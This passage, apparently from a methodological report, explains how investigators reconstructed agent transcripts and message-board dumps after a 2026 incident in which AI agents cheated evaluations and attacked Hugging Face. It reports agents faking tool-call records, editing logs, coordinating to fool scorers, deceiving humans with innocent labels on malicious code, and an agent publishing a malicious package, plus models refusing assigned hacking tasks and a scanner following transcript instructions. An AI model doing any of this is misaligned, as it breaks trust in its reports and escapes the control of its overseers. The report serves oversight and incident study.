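These figures make the method look better than it is, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They could test it only by hiding existing readings, which come in clusters because an agent that checks the time once often does so again soon. They also required another reading nearby on each side of the hidden one. The test therefore covers the stretches of the transcripts with the most readings, whereas the method is most needed in long stretches without any. It also provides little evidence about the beginnings and ends, where there is a reading on one side at most and the estimate depends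 on extending a trend or on the approximate start and end times.

A second test was fairer but much smaller. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, ten with a reading and ten with only an estimate. The readings were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. However, with ten successes out of ten in each group, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 69 to 100 per cent, so a sizeable minority of readings or estimates could still have larger errors.

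The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show the broad sequence of events. For example, Wijk and colleagues place the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on July 11, and OpenAI gives 16:07. This agreement only partly confirms the reconstructed times, because the investigators took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines.

The recorded times are less reliable for establishing who did something first. One scan dated a case of tampering to before the message board existed. The investigators think either the time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or no tampering had occurred. At least three agents also appear to have faked tool calls before the agent whose method spread across the board, but the investigators accept that inaccurate times could have created this impression.

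### Tool-call records that the agents altered

The investigators found faked tool calls in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the final set. Their scan missed some known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. In one test, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

All the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small tests like this one and easy to spot. The agents had to take visible steps to set them up, so a transcript shows that an agent had gained the ability to fake results, even if it does not show everything the agent did afterwards. The agents also showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, in which they discussed the fakes openly. An investigator can therefore look for places where an agent's reasoning doesn't match its recorded actions.

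More ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. The investigators searched for subtler fakes and found none. They argue that agents could not have gone from crude tests to perfect concealment without some visible steps in between. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied, when the agents were developing their methods on a board the investigators could read, but it is much less reassuring about the week after.

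The faked results also show that storing a log safely is not enough. Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their own sandboxes, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. The transcripts still contained the faked results, which were already false when that mechanism recorded them.

An investigator should therefore treat a tool-call record as evidence of what the software reported. If the agent could interfere with the software that ran the command, the record may not show what actually ran. A few faked entries make little difference to a count over hundreds of transcripts, such as the estimate that 700 agents joined the attack. But a claim that rests on a single command, such as that an agent deleted a certain file, needs support from a second record.

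OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". A post on the forum LessWrong, *the agents used better integrity primitives than their*, goes further than the evidence in treating the 96 transcripts as proof that this is false. OpenAI may have meant that no agent rewrote a stored log, which agrees with what the investigators found. But if its monitors read the same outputs as the investigators, some of what they read was fake, and the statement is at best misleading.

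The post also proposes a remedy from computer security, in which software outside the agent's control would sign each tool-call record with a secret key that the agent does not hold. Each record would also contain a fingerprint of the one before, so removing or changing a record would break the chain. This would have made the gaps left by resets obvious. It would have prevented the fakes only if the agents could not reach the signing software, because a valid signature on a false output proves only where the record came from. In July, agents had replaced part of the system that handled their tool calls, so better isolation would have had to come first.

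### Checking against other records

The best protection against an altered log is another record of the same event that the agent could not have changed. The server that receives a command often keeps one. If a transcript shows an agent uploading a file to Hugging Face, for example, the company's own logs should show the file arriving at the same time. Investigators can start with the few actions on which their conclusions depend and do not have to check every one.

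Hugging Face's reconstruction is valuable for this purpose, but the roughly 17,600 actions in it came from logs on an outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base, according to the summary quoted by Schneier. The agents had full control of that computer, so in principle they could have altered its logs as well. Hugging Face strengthened the evidence by matching the actions with records from its own platform. It recovered only some of the outside computer's logs, so its total is a minimum. The recovered actions run from July 9 to July 13, longer than the two and a half days that The Decoder reported.

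The timing of the two companies' inquiries makes comparing them more useful. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack, so OpenAI's account cannot have influenced it. When OpenAI's staff then examined files the agents had stored with an outside service, they found Hugging Face login credentials. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these because it knew an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package store in its own evidence. These matches are hard to explain unless both companies were looking at the same attack. Later documents are less independent, since Hugging Face's detailed timeline relies on OpenAI for how the agents escaped from their sandboxes.

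OpenAI (2026) also asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. Such a review can correct mistakes in a developer's account, but it adds less to an independent investigation if the advisers don't publish what they examined, because outsiders then learn the result only from the developer.

Staff can explain things that logs don't record, such as how colleagues selected a dataset or why a system was rebuilt. The investigators depended on staff testimony for the period before July 7. They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package store on July 6, and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between. Such testimony comes from the organisation under investigation, so it is most useful when it leads to something investigators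 can test.

OpenAI said that the transcripts were unredacted. Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction, and matching messages on the board to the actions that wrote them provides some independent support. If OpenAI had removed many of those actions, the investigators would have found more unmatched messages than resets and missing endings could explain. This test could not detect the removal of reasoning or of actions that left no message.

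## Turning a raw dump into a searchable set of messages

Even a nearly complete record can be impossible to read. OpenAI's copy of the message board was a dump, or bulk copy, of one part of its package store, and contained about 20 million files and directories. Most of these were not messages, and most of the rest were fragments of larger files. Wijk and colleagues extracted about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages using text rules, which match patterns of characters and need no language model to run. AI agents worked out the details of most of the rules, and the investigators are not fully confident that every rule does what they intended. But they published many of them, so other people can look for mistakes.

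### Filtering by prefix

Agents posted to the board by creating directories in the store and using the directory names as messages. The tool they used to read the board listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so names beginning with "zz" appeared first. The agents used this prefix consistently. Filtering the dump for it leaves 1,200,597 entries, about 6 per cent of the total, and the investigators worked directly only with these.

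The investigators also needed to check what the filter had discarded, because an error at this stage would affect everything that followed. They and an OpenAI researcher examined a random sample of the other 18.8 million entries, selected by GPT-5.6 Sol. The sampled entries did not look like intentional communication. More than 90 per cent seemed related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks, mostly because agents had tried to reach relevant web addresses or exchange data with outside computers through the store. Fewer than 5 per cent looked like ordinary package-store traffic. The discarded entries are therefore irrelevant to a study of what the agents told one another, but useful for studying what they tried to reach on the internet.

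A random sample shows what most of the discarded entries are, but it is weak evidence that something rare is absent. If 0.3 per cent of the discarded entries were messages, a sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none, and 0.3 per cent of 18.8 million is about 56,000, almost as many messages as the investigators found. Searching all the discarded entries for the names of known agents would be a stronger test, and a text rule could do it with little computation. The investigators also had some reassurance from their scans of the transcripts, which suggested that only a small minority of communication took place elsewhere.

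### Putting the files back together

The store limited the length of a name, so an agent that wanted to share a program had to cut it into pieces. It usually encoded the file as a long string of letters and digits and posted each piece as a separate entry. These pieces make up 87 per cent of the 1.2 million entries. Agents numbered and labelled them in many different ways, so the investigators could not rely on a single pattern. They rebuilt the files in four steps:

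1. Group the entries that seem to belong together. The rules look for names that share a beginning and differ in a number, as in "12 of 300", or that contain a label such as FILE or BACKUP.
2. Put each group in numerical order, remove the labels and join the contents.
3. Decode the result and test whether it is a valid file of a known type, such as a compressed archive or a Python program.
4. Record each group that passes as a complete file. If a group fails, record it as an incomplete file when it contains the characteristic opening of a file format, or when its labels and numbering strongly suggest a file. Leave the other groups uncategorised.

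The investigators deliberately made the grouping rules too broad, so the groups included many entries that were not files. This did little harm because the later test could reject those entries, whereas a narrow rule would have permanently excluded real files.

The procedure recovered 4,489 complete files from 619,366 entries and identified 1,366 incomplete ones from another 428,803. Incomplete files averaged 314 pieces, compared with 138 for complete ones. Some such loss is expected, because longer files have more pieces to lose and take longer to send, which leaves more time for an interruption. Another 918 groups were not clearly files, and 13,088 single entries resembled pieces but belonged to no group.

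The validity test is stricter for some types of file than for others. Compressed archives usually include a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, which no longer matches if a piece is missing or out of place. In total, 3,684 archives were complete, making up most of the complete files, and the other 1,103 archives (23 per cent) were corrupted or partial. All 120 plain text files passed, probably because a text file that has lost its middle is still valid.

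A file can also be valid without anyone having understood it. The investigators ran or inspected only a small part of what they had decoded, and 28 of the complete files were in an encrypted format.

Rebuilding the files let the investigators count each one once. Otherwise, a file in 500 pieces would have counted as much as 500 questions in a chart of the board's activity. They labelled every piece with the number of pieces in its file, *n*, so that they could count it as 1/*n* of a file. If an agent posted 300 of a file's 500 pieces before noon and the other 200 afterwards, the morning counts as 0.6 of a file and the afternoon as 0.4. Where agents had stated in the names how many pieces to expect, the investigators checked that number against the number they found, and the two matched in the vast majority of cases.

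### Sorting messages by how they begin

Agents tended to put a word for the type of message, such as ASK, ANSWER or HOLD, straight after the prefix. The investigators' rules sort each message into one of five categories by this word. These categories, the file pieces and the remainder together account for every entry with the prefix.

| Category | Typical openings | Whole dump | July 7–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
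| Information or ideas | Answer, reply, urgent, idea | 37,597 | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | Ask, help, request, check | 19,327 | 19,261 |
| Results | Result, report, done, offer | 6,753 | 6,716 |
| Coordination | Hold, assign, plan, veto | 3,854 | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | Various formats devised by agents | 3,146 | 3,115 |
| File pieces | File, backup, numbered pieces | 1,048,169 (5,855 files) | 972,978 (5,161 files) |
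| Uncategorised | None recognised | 81,751 | 75,169 |

The figure of about 63,000 messages matches only the first three categories, which add up to 63,363 for the week under investigation. Adding coordination and automated logs brings the total to 70,288. The difference doesn't affect the main findings, but any rate per message depends on which total is used.

Even these simple counts show how the board changed. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but most later messages shared information and ideas.

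The opening word is only a rough guide to a message's purpose. One of the main organisers ordered other agents to look for routes out of Hugging Face's network, but the message began with the letter R, which the rules treat as short for a reply. All replies count as information, so this order does not count as coordination. An urgent question counts as information for a similar reason. Coordination makes up about 5 per cent of the week's messages in the table, but the true share is probably higher.

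Automated logs were harder to find because agents kept inventing new formats for them. With an analysis agent's help, the investigators looked for messages posted at very regular intervals or in large batches and wrote rules for the formats they recognised. They expect this category to be very far from complete.

A second set of rules labelled features that can occur in any category, such as whether a message was in another agent's mailbox, a directory set aside for messages to that agent. These labels vary widely in quality. The rule for signed messages is one of the best. It picked out entries ending in a string with the length and characters of a signature. An analysis agent then tested each candidate mathematically against the 19 public keys that agents had posted by July 13, and 429 passed. The rule for messages addressed to a particular agent found 24,778, but the investigators suspect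 the true number is much higher because they made the rule strict to avoid false matches.

The weakest rule looked for messages from "trip-wires", small programs that agents left running to report when the scorer opened the file containing the flag. It found 351 candidates, but the investigators think most are false positives. Agents often set off their own trip-wires by accident, and the text of the resulting messages looks the same as that of real reports. A better rule would not help, because telling them apart requires knowing what else was happening when the program posted the message.

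### The uncategorised remainder

The rules categorised 93 per cent of the entries, but this overstates how well they handled messages, since most of the categorised entries were file pieces. Wijk and colleagues suspect that most of the 81,751 leftover entries are file pieces too, but estimate that a few thousand are messages. If that means between 3,000 and 7,000, the rules missed roughly 4 to 9 per cent of all the messages.

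The investigators chose not to add looser rules for these entries, to avoid putting more of them in the wrong categories. That was sensible for counting the common types of message, but it is riskier for finding a single unusual one, because a message that follows none of the usual conventions is especially likely to be left uncategorised. An investigator looking for a rare event should therefore search these entries too.

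### Preparing transcripts for analysis

Dubois and colleagues recommend putting transcripts in a database with their metadata, such as the model, the task, the time, the number of tokens and the score. Researchers can then select the transcripts relevant to a question before they search any text. Meridian Labs' documentation for the open-source library Inspect Scout gives an example of selecting transcripts from one set of tasks and one developer's models, then shuffling the order in which the program reads them. METR's *Running Scans* describes similar filters for the outcome of a run, its score and the type of agent.

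At this stage researchers also make formats consistent and remove personal information. They may add facts that the transcripts lack, such as the intended solution to a task, which makes shortcuts easier to recognise. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that every combination of model and test had the same number of runs. They ended up with 1,247 transcripts from four models attempting 15 hacking challenges.

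Removing incomplete runs makes sense when measuring a model's skill, because a computer crash reveals little about that skill. After an incident, the same step could remove some of the best evidence. The main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, were among the agents whose runs broke off early on July 12. Another agent faked a tool call, and its transcript ends about 22 seconds later, most likely because the attempt crashed its sandbox. Investigators should keep such runs and label them. The guide allows this, since it makes the treatment of incomplete logs depend on the purpose of the analysis.

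### Statistics and outliers

With the database in place, a researcher can calculate how long the transcripts are, how often tools failed and how often agents succeeded. Dubois and colleagues use such figures to decide which transcripts to open first. They suggest starting with runs that hit a token limit or came close to the maximum number of steps, which may mean a tool is faulty or the task is badly designed. A success after suspiciously few steps may mean the agent found a shortcut. Models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones are also worth examining.

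The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows what unusual transcript lengths can reveal. The institute had 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30 per cent of those from one model, which the institute calls B4, were close to 800 messages long. When researchers opened these, they found that 95 per cent of the model's messages were variations on a refusal. B4 had usually entered the refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate alone would have suggested that it had tried these tasks and failed, but in at least 30 per cent of its attempts it had not engaged with the task at all.

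Simple measurements also helped show when other models had given up. Three of the nine models wrote messages with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, while the rest typically wrote 100 or fewer. On ten tasks that no model solved, these long messages became more common later in the attempts and tended to appear where the models had stopped using their tools. A researcher first suspected this pattern after reading a small sample, and the measurements confirmed it and showed how widespread it was.

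### What keyword searches miss

The next step up from counting messages is searching for words inside a transcript. Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner* describes a fast, deterministic tool for this, so the same search of the same records always gives the same result. The tool shows up to 50 characters on either side of each match, which lets a reader quickly reject many false matches. Searching only for whole words prevents some of them. Without that option, a search for "hell" also finds every "shell", a common word in records of agents that work on a command line.

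A text rule finds only what its author thought to look for. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests, produced error messages containing a folder path with the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the model that it was being tested. A search for that word would have found the flaw immediately, but Dubois and colleagues report that researchers discovered it only later.

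Keyword searches work best when a model repeats the same wording. The UK AI Security Institute searched for the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and found it in 30 per cent of transcripts from one model, B4, and 10 per cent from another, B5. It also found a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31 per cent of B5's transcripts. These matches were decisive evidence of outright refusals and needed no interpretation.

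The same method failed in the example that Dubois and colleagues use throughout their guide. A model had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, and when they read some of its low-scoring runs, they found that it had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. To see how common this was, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search turned up a few cases, but when they checked the results by hand, they saw that models refused in many different ways, especially across generations, and that some clear refusals contained none of the expected words.

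More keywords would catch more of these refusals but also bring in more false matches. An agent might call a piece of code "dangerous" while working on it willingly, or say "sorry" after a typing mistake. No list of words would reliably identify an agent that never refuses but quietly works on something else. Once a researcher has removed the false matches, a keyword count is a minimum, and a count of zero is weak evidence that the behaviour did not occur. Dubois and colleagues had a language model read each transcript in full to find the refusals their keywords had missed.

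## Using language models to scan every transcript

A language model can recognise a refusal however the agent phrases it. It can also answer questions that no text rule could express, such as whether an agent knew it was going beyond its instructions. Dubois and colleagues could give a model each transcript whole. Many transcripts from the July incident were too long for that, so Wijk and colleagues had to give them to a model in pieces and then work out what the pieces meant as a whole.

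### How a sweep works

A sweep is one run of a scanner over a whole set of transcripts. The investigators had no such system on their first visit. They asked an analysis agent to check between 10 and 30 transcripts for a few behaviours, and they no longer remember everything they asked for. They also told an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims did not hold up. On the later visits they put one fixed question at a time to every transcript, as follows:

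1. Divide each transcript into context windows and give them to the model one by one.
2. State the behaviour sought, and supply a rubric (a written marking scheme) for judging how important or interesting an example is.
3. Have the model list the most relevant entries in the window, if there are any. For each entry it explains what is happening, adds a subcategory where one applies, and gives a rating from 1 to 5 with a reason.
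4. Have an analysis agent read the entries with the highest ratings, along with a random sample that includes some from every subcategory.
5. Let the analysis agent search the transcripts that these entries came from. It reads the surrounding passages, and sometimes tells a sub-agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
6. Have the analysis agent write up how common and how serious the behaviour seems to be, with the most notable examples.
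7. Read the write-up, and inspect selected passages in the original.

In the billing example, a sweep for violated instructions might return the tool call that changed the expected number in the test. It might come with an explanation that the agent had just acknowledged the ban on editing tests, the subcategory "edited a forbidden file", and a rating of 4.

A list of entries is more useful than a yes or no for each transcript because it shows the next reader where to look in a text that may run to thousands of pages. The ratings put the most likely examples first. The random sample guards against errors in the ratings, and taking some entries from every subcategory keeps the most common kind of example from crowding out the rest.

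The number of entries also does not measure how often the behaviour occurred, because the model lists only the most relevant entries in each window. A model that sees one window at a time can also miss behaviour that spans several, such as a promise made in one and broken in the next. The search in step 5 can catch this behaviour, but only where the model has already flagged something.

Outside investigators may also need special access to the scanning model. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which normally runs with classifiers that block help with hacking. Transcripts of a cyberattack trigger the classifiers, so OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them. The investigators describe this access as crucial to their work.

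### The twelve sweeps of August 2026

The investigators developed eight sweeps on their second visit and added four on their third, when they ran all twelve over the full set of about 1,300 transcripts.

| Behaviour sought | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face, or clearly helping the attack | About 700 agents took part |
| Communicating outside the main message board | Agents used several other channels, in the package store and elsewhere |
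| Deleting or changing messages on the board | Some agents tried, and none visibly succeeded |
| Hacking other parties as a step towards Hugging Face | A quick reading showed no major target besides OpenAI itself |
| Joining large projects with other agents | They had no time to use most of the results |
| Forming sophisticated teams | They had no time to use most of the results |
| Helping other agents without clear benefit to one's own task | Many did, and some risked failing their own task |
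| Deceiving humans | Some agents attached innocent descriptions to malicious code |
| Evading automated security in sophisticated ways | They used only examples from an earlier run on 285 transcripts |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many tried, and further analysis found faked tool calls in 96 transcripts |
| Manipulating one's own chain of thought to fool the scorer | They found no evidence of it |
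| Alerting humans to the cheating or the attack | Three to six agents briefly considered it |

Some of the most useful discoveries came from sweeps designed to find something else. The sweep for deleted messages showed that agents were also communicating through "property" fields, which are labels attached to files in the package store. The sweep for alternative channels had missed this, so the overlap between the two was worth the extra computing.

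The investigators found the faked tool calls in a similar way. An earlier sweep for deception had missed them, but the investigators came across some while following up its results, and only then wrote a sweep specifically for tampering. A scanner looks for what its question describes, so investigators cannot settle their list of questions before they start reading.

A sweep reduces a very large amount of text to a smaller amount, but someone still has to read it, and the investigators did not have time to use all of their results. The questions about joint projects and teams bear directly on whether agents collaborated significantly, which was one of the seven questions the investigators had agreed to answer. They answered that question mainly by another method.

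### Matching writers with readers

Messages on the board were hard to understand on their own. Agents wrote in capitals and abbreviations, with underscores instead of spaces, to fit a length limit. One asked another to "EXPLORE_WAY_TO_BIND_FORGE_TO_XML_EFFECT". The copy of the board did not show why an agent had written a message, who read it, or what the reader did next.

Near the end of their last visit, the investigators used the transcripts to supply this context. For each context window, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. A message counted as read only if the agent did something non-trivial with it. The model recorded each message's type, such as an assignment, a question or a file, and used the surrounding text to summarise what the message meant. It also extracted names and codes that identified the message, because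 the full wording was not always clear from one window.

The investigators could then match the messages that agents had written with those that others had read. Each matched message came with context from both sides, often including the writer's reasons for sending it and the reader's response. This made the board much easier to follow, although the investigators still do not know what "bind forge" means.

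The resulting database covers about 110,000 messages, but the board held only about 75,000 identified messages and files for the week. Wijk and colleagues estimate that between 2 and 10 per cent of the entries are duplicates, created when the method failed to match a written message with a read one. Even 10 per cent would be 11,000 entries, or around a third of the excess. They suspect that most of the remaining excess consists of messages that agents tried to post but could not, for example because they were too long.

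The database cannot reveal missing transcripts, because the method starts from the transcripts investigators already have. Investigators still need message tracing to detect missing ones, although its exhaustive searches are practical only for a sample of the board.

With the context in place, the investigators could sort messages by the work they belonged to. They gave an analysis agent rough notes on the projects they had noticed, and the agent developed a scheme of 56 categories, which it refined by trying them out on the database. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned each message to a category. The investigators did this at the last minute and never checked exactly how much context Terra received. They call the scheme "flawed but detailed".

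They grouped the 56 categories into broader ones before publishing the results. Terra often confused attempts to tamper with transcripts and attempts to trick the scorer directly, so they merged these two groups. This lost a distinction that matters to anyone studying concealment, but a chart that kept the groups separate would have looked more precise than the labels were.

Some of the main findings about how the agents organised themselves come from these labels. By July 10, most messages were about ways of fooling the scorer. On the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60 per cent of messages and files were about the attack on Hugging Face. The organiser PHASEONE sent around 20 per cent of all assignments on July 9, but only about 5 per cent by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active.

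Counting messages gives the same weight to one that nobody acted on and one that redirected a hundred agents. The investigators therefore also rated each reading of a message from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it was doing, then added up the squared ratings. A message that makes three agents drop everything scores 3 × 5² = 75, while one that 50 agents read and barely react to scores 50 × 1² = 50. Squaring is an arbitrary choice that gives great weight to the top rating, so the results are best read alongside the plain counts. Around the time agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, the attack accounted for a majority of all communication but 90 per cent of the communication rated very important.

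### Writing instructions for a scanner

Meridian Labs' documentation includes a one-line scanner for reward hacking, which is when a model appears to solve a task in a way its user did not intend. The prompt is just a question about whether the conversation contains any reward hacking, and Meridian Labs warns that it is not a good prompt for real use. Dubois and colleagues describe what a better prompt should contain, but they present their rules as considerations that still need systematic research.

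Every category needs a definition. Dubois and colleagues defined four categories for refusals in their hacking tests: the agent makes an earnest attempt; refuses at some point but makes real progress; avoids the task without saying so; or refuses persistently and never tries. Without such definitions, the model applies its own threshold, which can change the result a great deal. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

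A numerical scale needs a definition for each number, and even then models sometimes cluster their answers around a few values, such as the two extremes. This is a reason to use the 1-to-5 ratings in the August sweeps to sort entries rather than treat them as measurements.

Examples show the model which passages meet the definition and which do not. Dubois and colleagues recommend including both kinds, with step-by-step reasoning. They also advise adding facts that the transcript may lack. For instance, a model looking for cheating does better if the prompt explains how the designers expected an agent to solve the task.

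An "other" category is useful because researchers write their categories after reading only a small share of the transcripts. If the model has to choose from a fixed list, it will put an unfamiliar behaviour in the nearest category or leave it out. If it can choose "other" and must explain each use, a person can review these cases together and decide whether to add a category.

A scanning model should quote or point to the passage that supports its answer, because these models sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. A citation makes such errors less common and lets a person check the answer quickly. Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking the model for its explanation before its grade. The grade is then more likely to follow from the explanation, and a reader can see when the model has misunderstood the question. The benefit is smaller for models that already reason before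 they answer.

A scanning model may follow instructions in the transcript that were meant for the agent. When Dubois and colleagues tried their refusal scanner on a few transcripts, the model sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript. The remedy is to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends and to tell the model that its only job is to grade it. Scanning models also sometimes refuse to analyse unpleasant material, and a carelessly written program can record this as a clean result. The overview of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* includes a simple custom scanner that treats any answer not starting with "yes" as a no, so it would record the reply "I cannot assess this" as finding nothing.

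#### How much to show the model

Long transcripts usually need chunking, or splitting into smaller pieces, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text and are poor at counting across it. The right chunk size depends on the behaviour being looked for. A command that timed out can be identified from a single tool call, but an inconsistency may be visible only over a whole run. Dubois and colleagues kept their transcripts whole, and decided against saving computation by stopping at the first refusal, because an agent that refuses at first may comply later.

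Researchers must also decide whether the scanner should see the agent's reasoning. In one of the four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic asked METR to examine, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. As it did so, it repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic later ran a monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness on the transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When staff removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

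In another experiment, Anthropic staff showed each tool output from that run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the agent in the original run had clearly done so for about 1 per cent. Reviewing small pieces can therefore do more than save memory, because a model that has not read the agent's account of events is less likely to adopt it.

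However, removing the reasoning every time would be a mistake. In a different incident, an internal research model stopped after realising that it had broken into a real company's system. The same monitor caught this case, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the agent had not written about the harm. Investigators with enough resources should therefore scan the transcripts both with and without the reasoning, and read the passages where the results differ.

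### Three tools and what they let a person check

Investigators can use existing tools instead of building their own. The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Transluce offers Docent. In October 2026, researchers from the institute and Meridian Labs released Transect, which is built on Inspect Scout. All three tools use language models to label transcripts, but they show the user different things.

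#### Inspect Scout

Scout is the closest of the three to the sweeps described above. The user writes a question, chooses the transcripts and runs the scanner over all of them. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* gives the example of a chat in which someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant declines. Scout numbers the messages and prompts a model to judge whether the assistant refused. The model has to explain its answer, cite messages by number and finish with a yes-or-no line. Scout stores the answer and explanation in a table and turns the message numbers into references that a reader can follow.

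The user can also label transcripts by hand and have Scout compare these labels with the scanner's answers. METR's *Running Scout Scans* gives examples of scanners METR uses in this system, including one for broken test environments and one for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

By default, Scout leaves out system messages, the standing instructions that a developer gives an agent at the start. This shortens the text, but the omitted messages may contain a rule that the agent broke. For example, Anthropic's agents learned from a system message that they had no internet access. A scanner using the default setting could not have compared their behaviour with that information.

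#### Docent

Docent is useful when the user has not yet settled on an exact question. The user describes the question in ordinary language, and a coding agent writes a plan for answering it. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a plan combines database queries, which select or count records by fixed rules, with readings by a language model. For example, a plan to find out why agents tried to open nonexistent files might select 100 transcripts, have a model read each one separately, and then give all 100 answers to a model that groups them by cause.

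The user sees the plan as a series of steps, each with its inputs, instructions and output, and can require approval before any model reading starts. That lets the user catch a badly worded question before paying for the answer. If the user chooses to approve everything automatically, the plan is only a record of what happened.

The final report cites the agent runs behind each claim, and Transluce's *Search and clustering* says that citations to transcripts appear as clickable links. But Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that a step can cite only what it received directly. In the example, the model that grouped the causes received 100 short answers and no transcripts, so anyone checking one of its groups has to go back through the plan to the individual answers, and then to the passages they cite.

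#### Transect

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present software for making a single very long run readable. It places everything that happened on one timeline, with one turn for each output from the agent. Some information, such as the tokens used, messages from a human operator, and the points where the agent's older text was condensed, comes straight from the log. Language models label what the agent was doing in each phase. A reviewer can see, for instance, whether the agent changed its approach just after it lost part of its earlier text, and can click through to the transcript at that point.

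Their example is an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 that had to turn a machine learning research problem into a finished paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89 per cent of the tokens. The timeline showed that most of the activity went into practical operations and writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues argue that good science probably requires such an effort. Someone who read only the finished paper might not have noticed that it was missing.

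The timeline could mislead a reviewer in two ways. It counts turns rather than minutes, so an hour's wait can look the same as a quick reply. Its built-in labels for sub-agents also describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. When sub-agents produce nine tenths of the text, a reviewer who relied on these labels would know more about what the main agent intended than about what resulted.

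Transect's strongest feature is its record of how the labels were produced. The user defines the categories in advance in a file that applies to every run of the same kind of test, and the software stores this file with the choice of model and each judgement. Pilditch and colleagues worry that without such a record, analysts can reach almost any conclusion through a series of reasonable-looking choices about the model, the rubric and the size of the pieces. It would have helped the August investigators, who could no longer recall some of their first scans. Transect can also ask one model several times, or several models once each, and show how far the answers agree, though its developers stress that agreement does not show that an answer is correct.

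For the 1,300 transcripts from the July incident, an investigator would probably start with Scout or Docent and use Transect only for a few runs worth following from beginning to end, such as those of the main coordinators. All three tools link their labels to the passages that a scanner flagged, which makes those passages easy to check but doesn't help an investigator find the ones the scanner missed.

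### Scanning in stages

Some collections are too large for even a language model to read every transcript closely, so investigators usually scan in stages. They run a quick, cheap test on every transcript, then have a capable model read only the ones the test flags. Anthropic adopted this approach after a faster search had failed.

The first attempt was the July review that found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23 and found all three the next day. It covered the 141,006 runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet.

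Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it used AI agents to search for the relevant ones. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic's staff noticed the omission only when they were gathering transcripts to share with METR. Asking the scanner a better question would not have helped, because the transcript with the fourth incident was not among those it scanned. The discovery also shows that an outside investigation can be useful before it begins, because the developer has to work out exactly what records it has.

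Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in its July review. These included all transcripts from the team that runs its security tests, along with many from tests unrelated to security, training runs and sub-agents. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude then reviewed all of these in the second stage, about 65 times the number in the July review. The scan found the four known incidents again, and no others of similar or greater severity.

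The wider search corrects the earlier mistake because the first stage checked every transcript for signs of internet access, so nobody had to decide in advance which tests might have had it. Such signs are also common in innocent transcripts, which explains why so many went on to the second stage. Passing on too many transcripts is better than passing on too few, because the second stage can discard false alarms but can't recover real cases that the first stage missed. If the first stage keeps 95 per cent of the real cases and the second recognises 90 per cent of those, the two together find 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise the total above 95 per cent.

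The scan found the four known incidents again, including the Mythos 5 case, in which the agent's reasoning had misled a different monitor. This is some evidence that both stages work. But all four took place in tests built by the same outside company, and in all of them an agent attacked real systems over an open internet connection, so finding them is weaker evidence that the scan would catch other kinds of incident. A filter for internet access would miss an agent that deceived its user without going online. A random sample of the 472 million discarded transcripts would help show what the filter misses, as the investigators' sample of discarded entries did for the message board.

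## Measuring what the scans get wrong

Investigators need to measure a scanner's errors because the number of flags it produces can be far from the number of real cases. One of several ways to do this is to read a random sample of what a filter discarded.

### Precision, recall and prevalence

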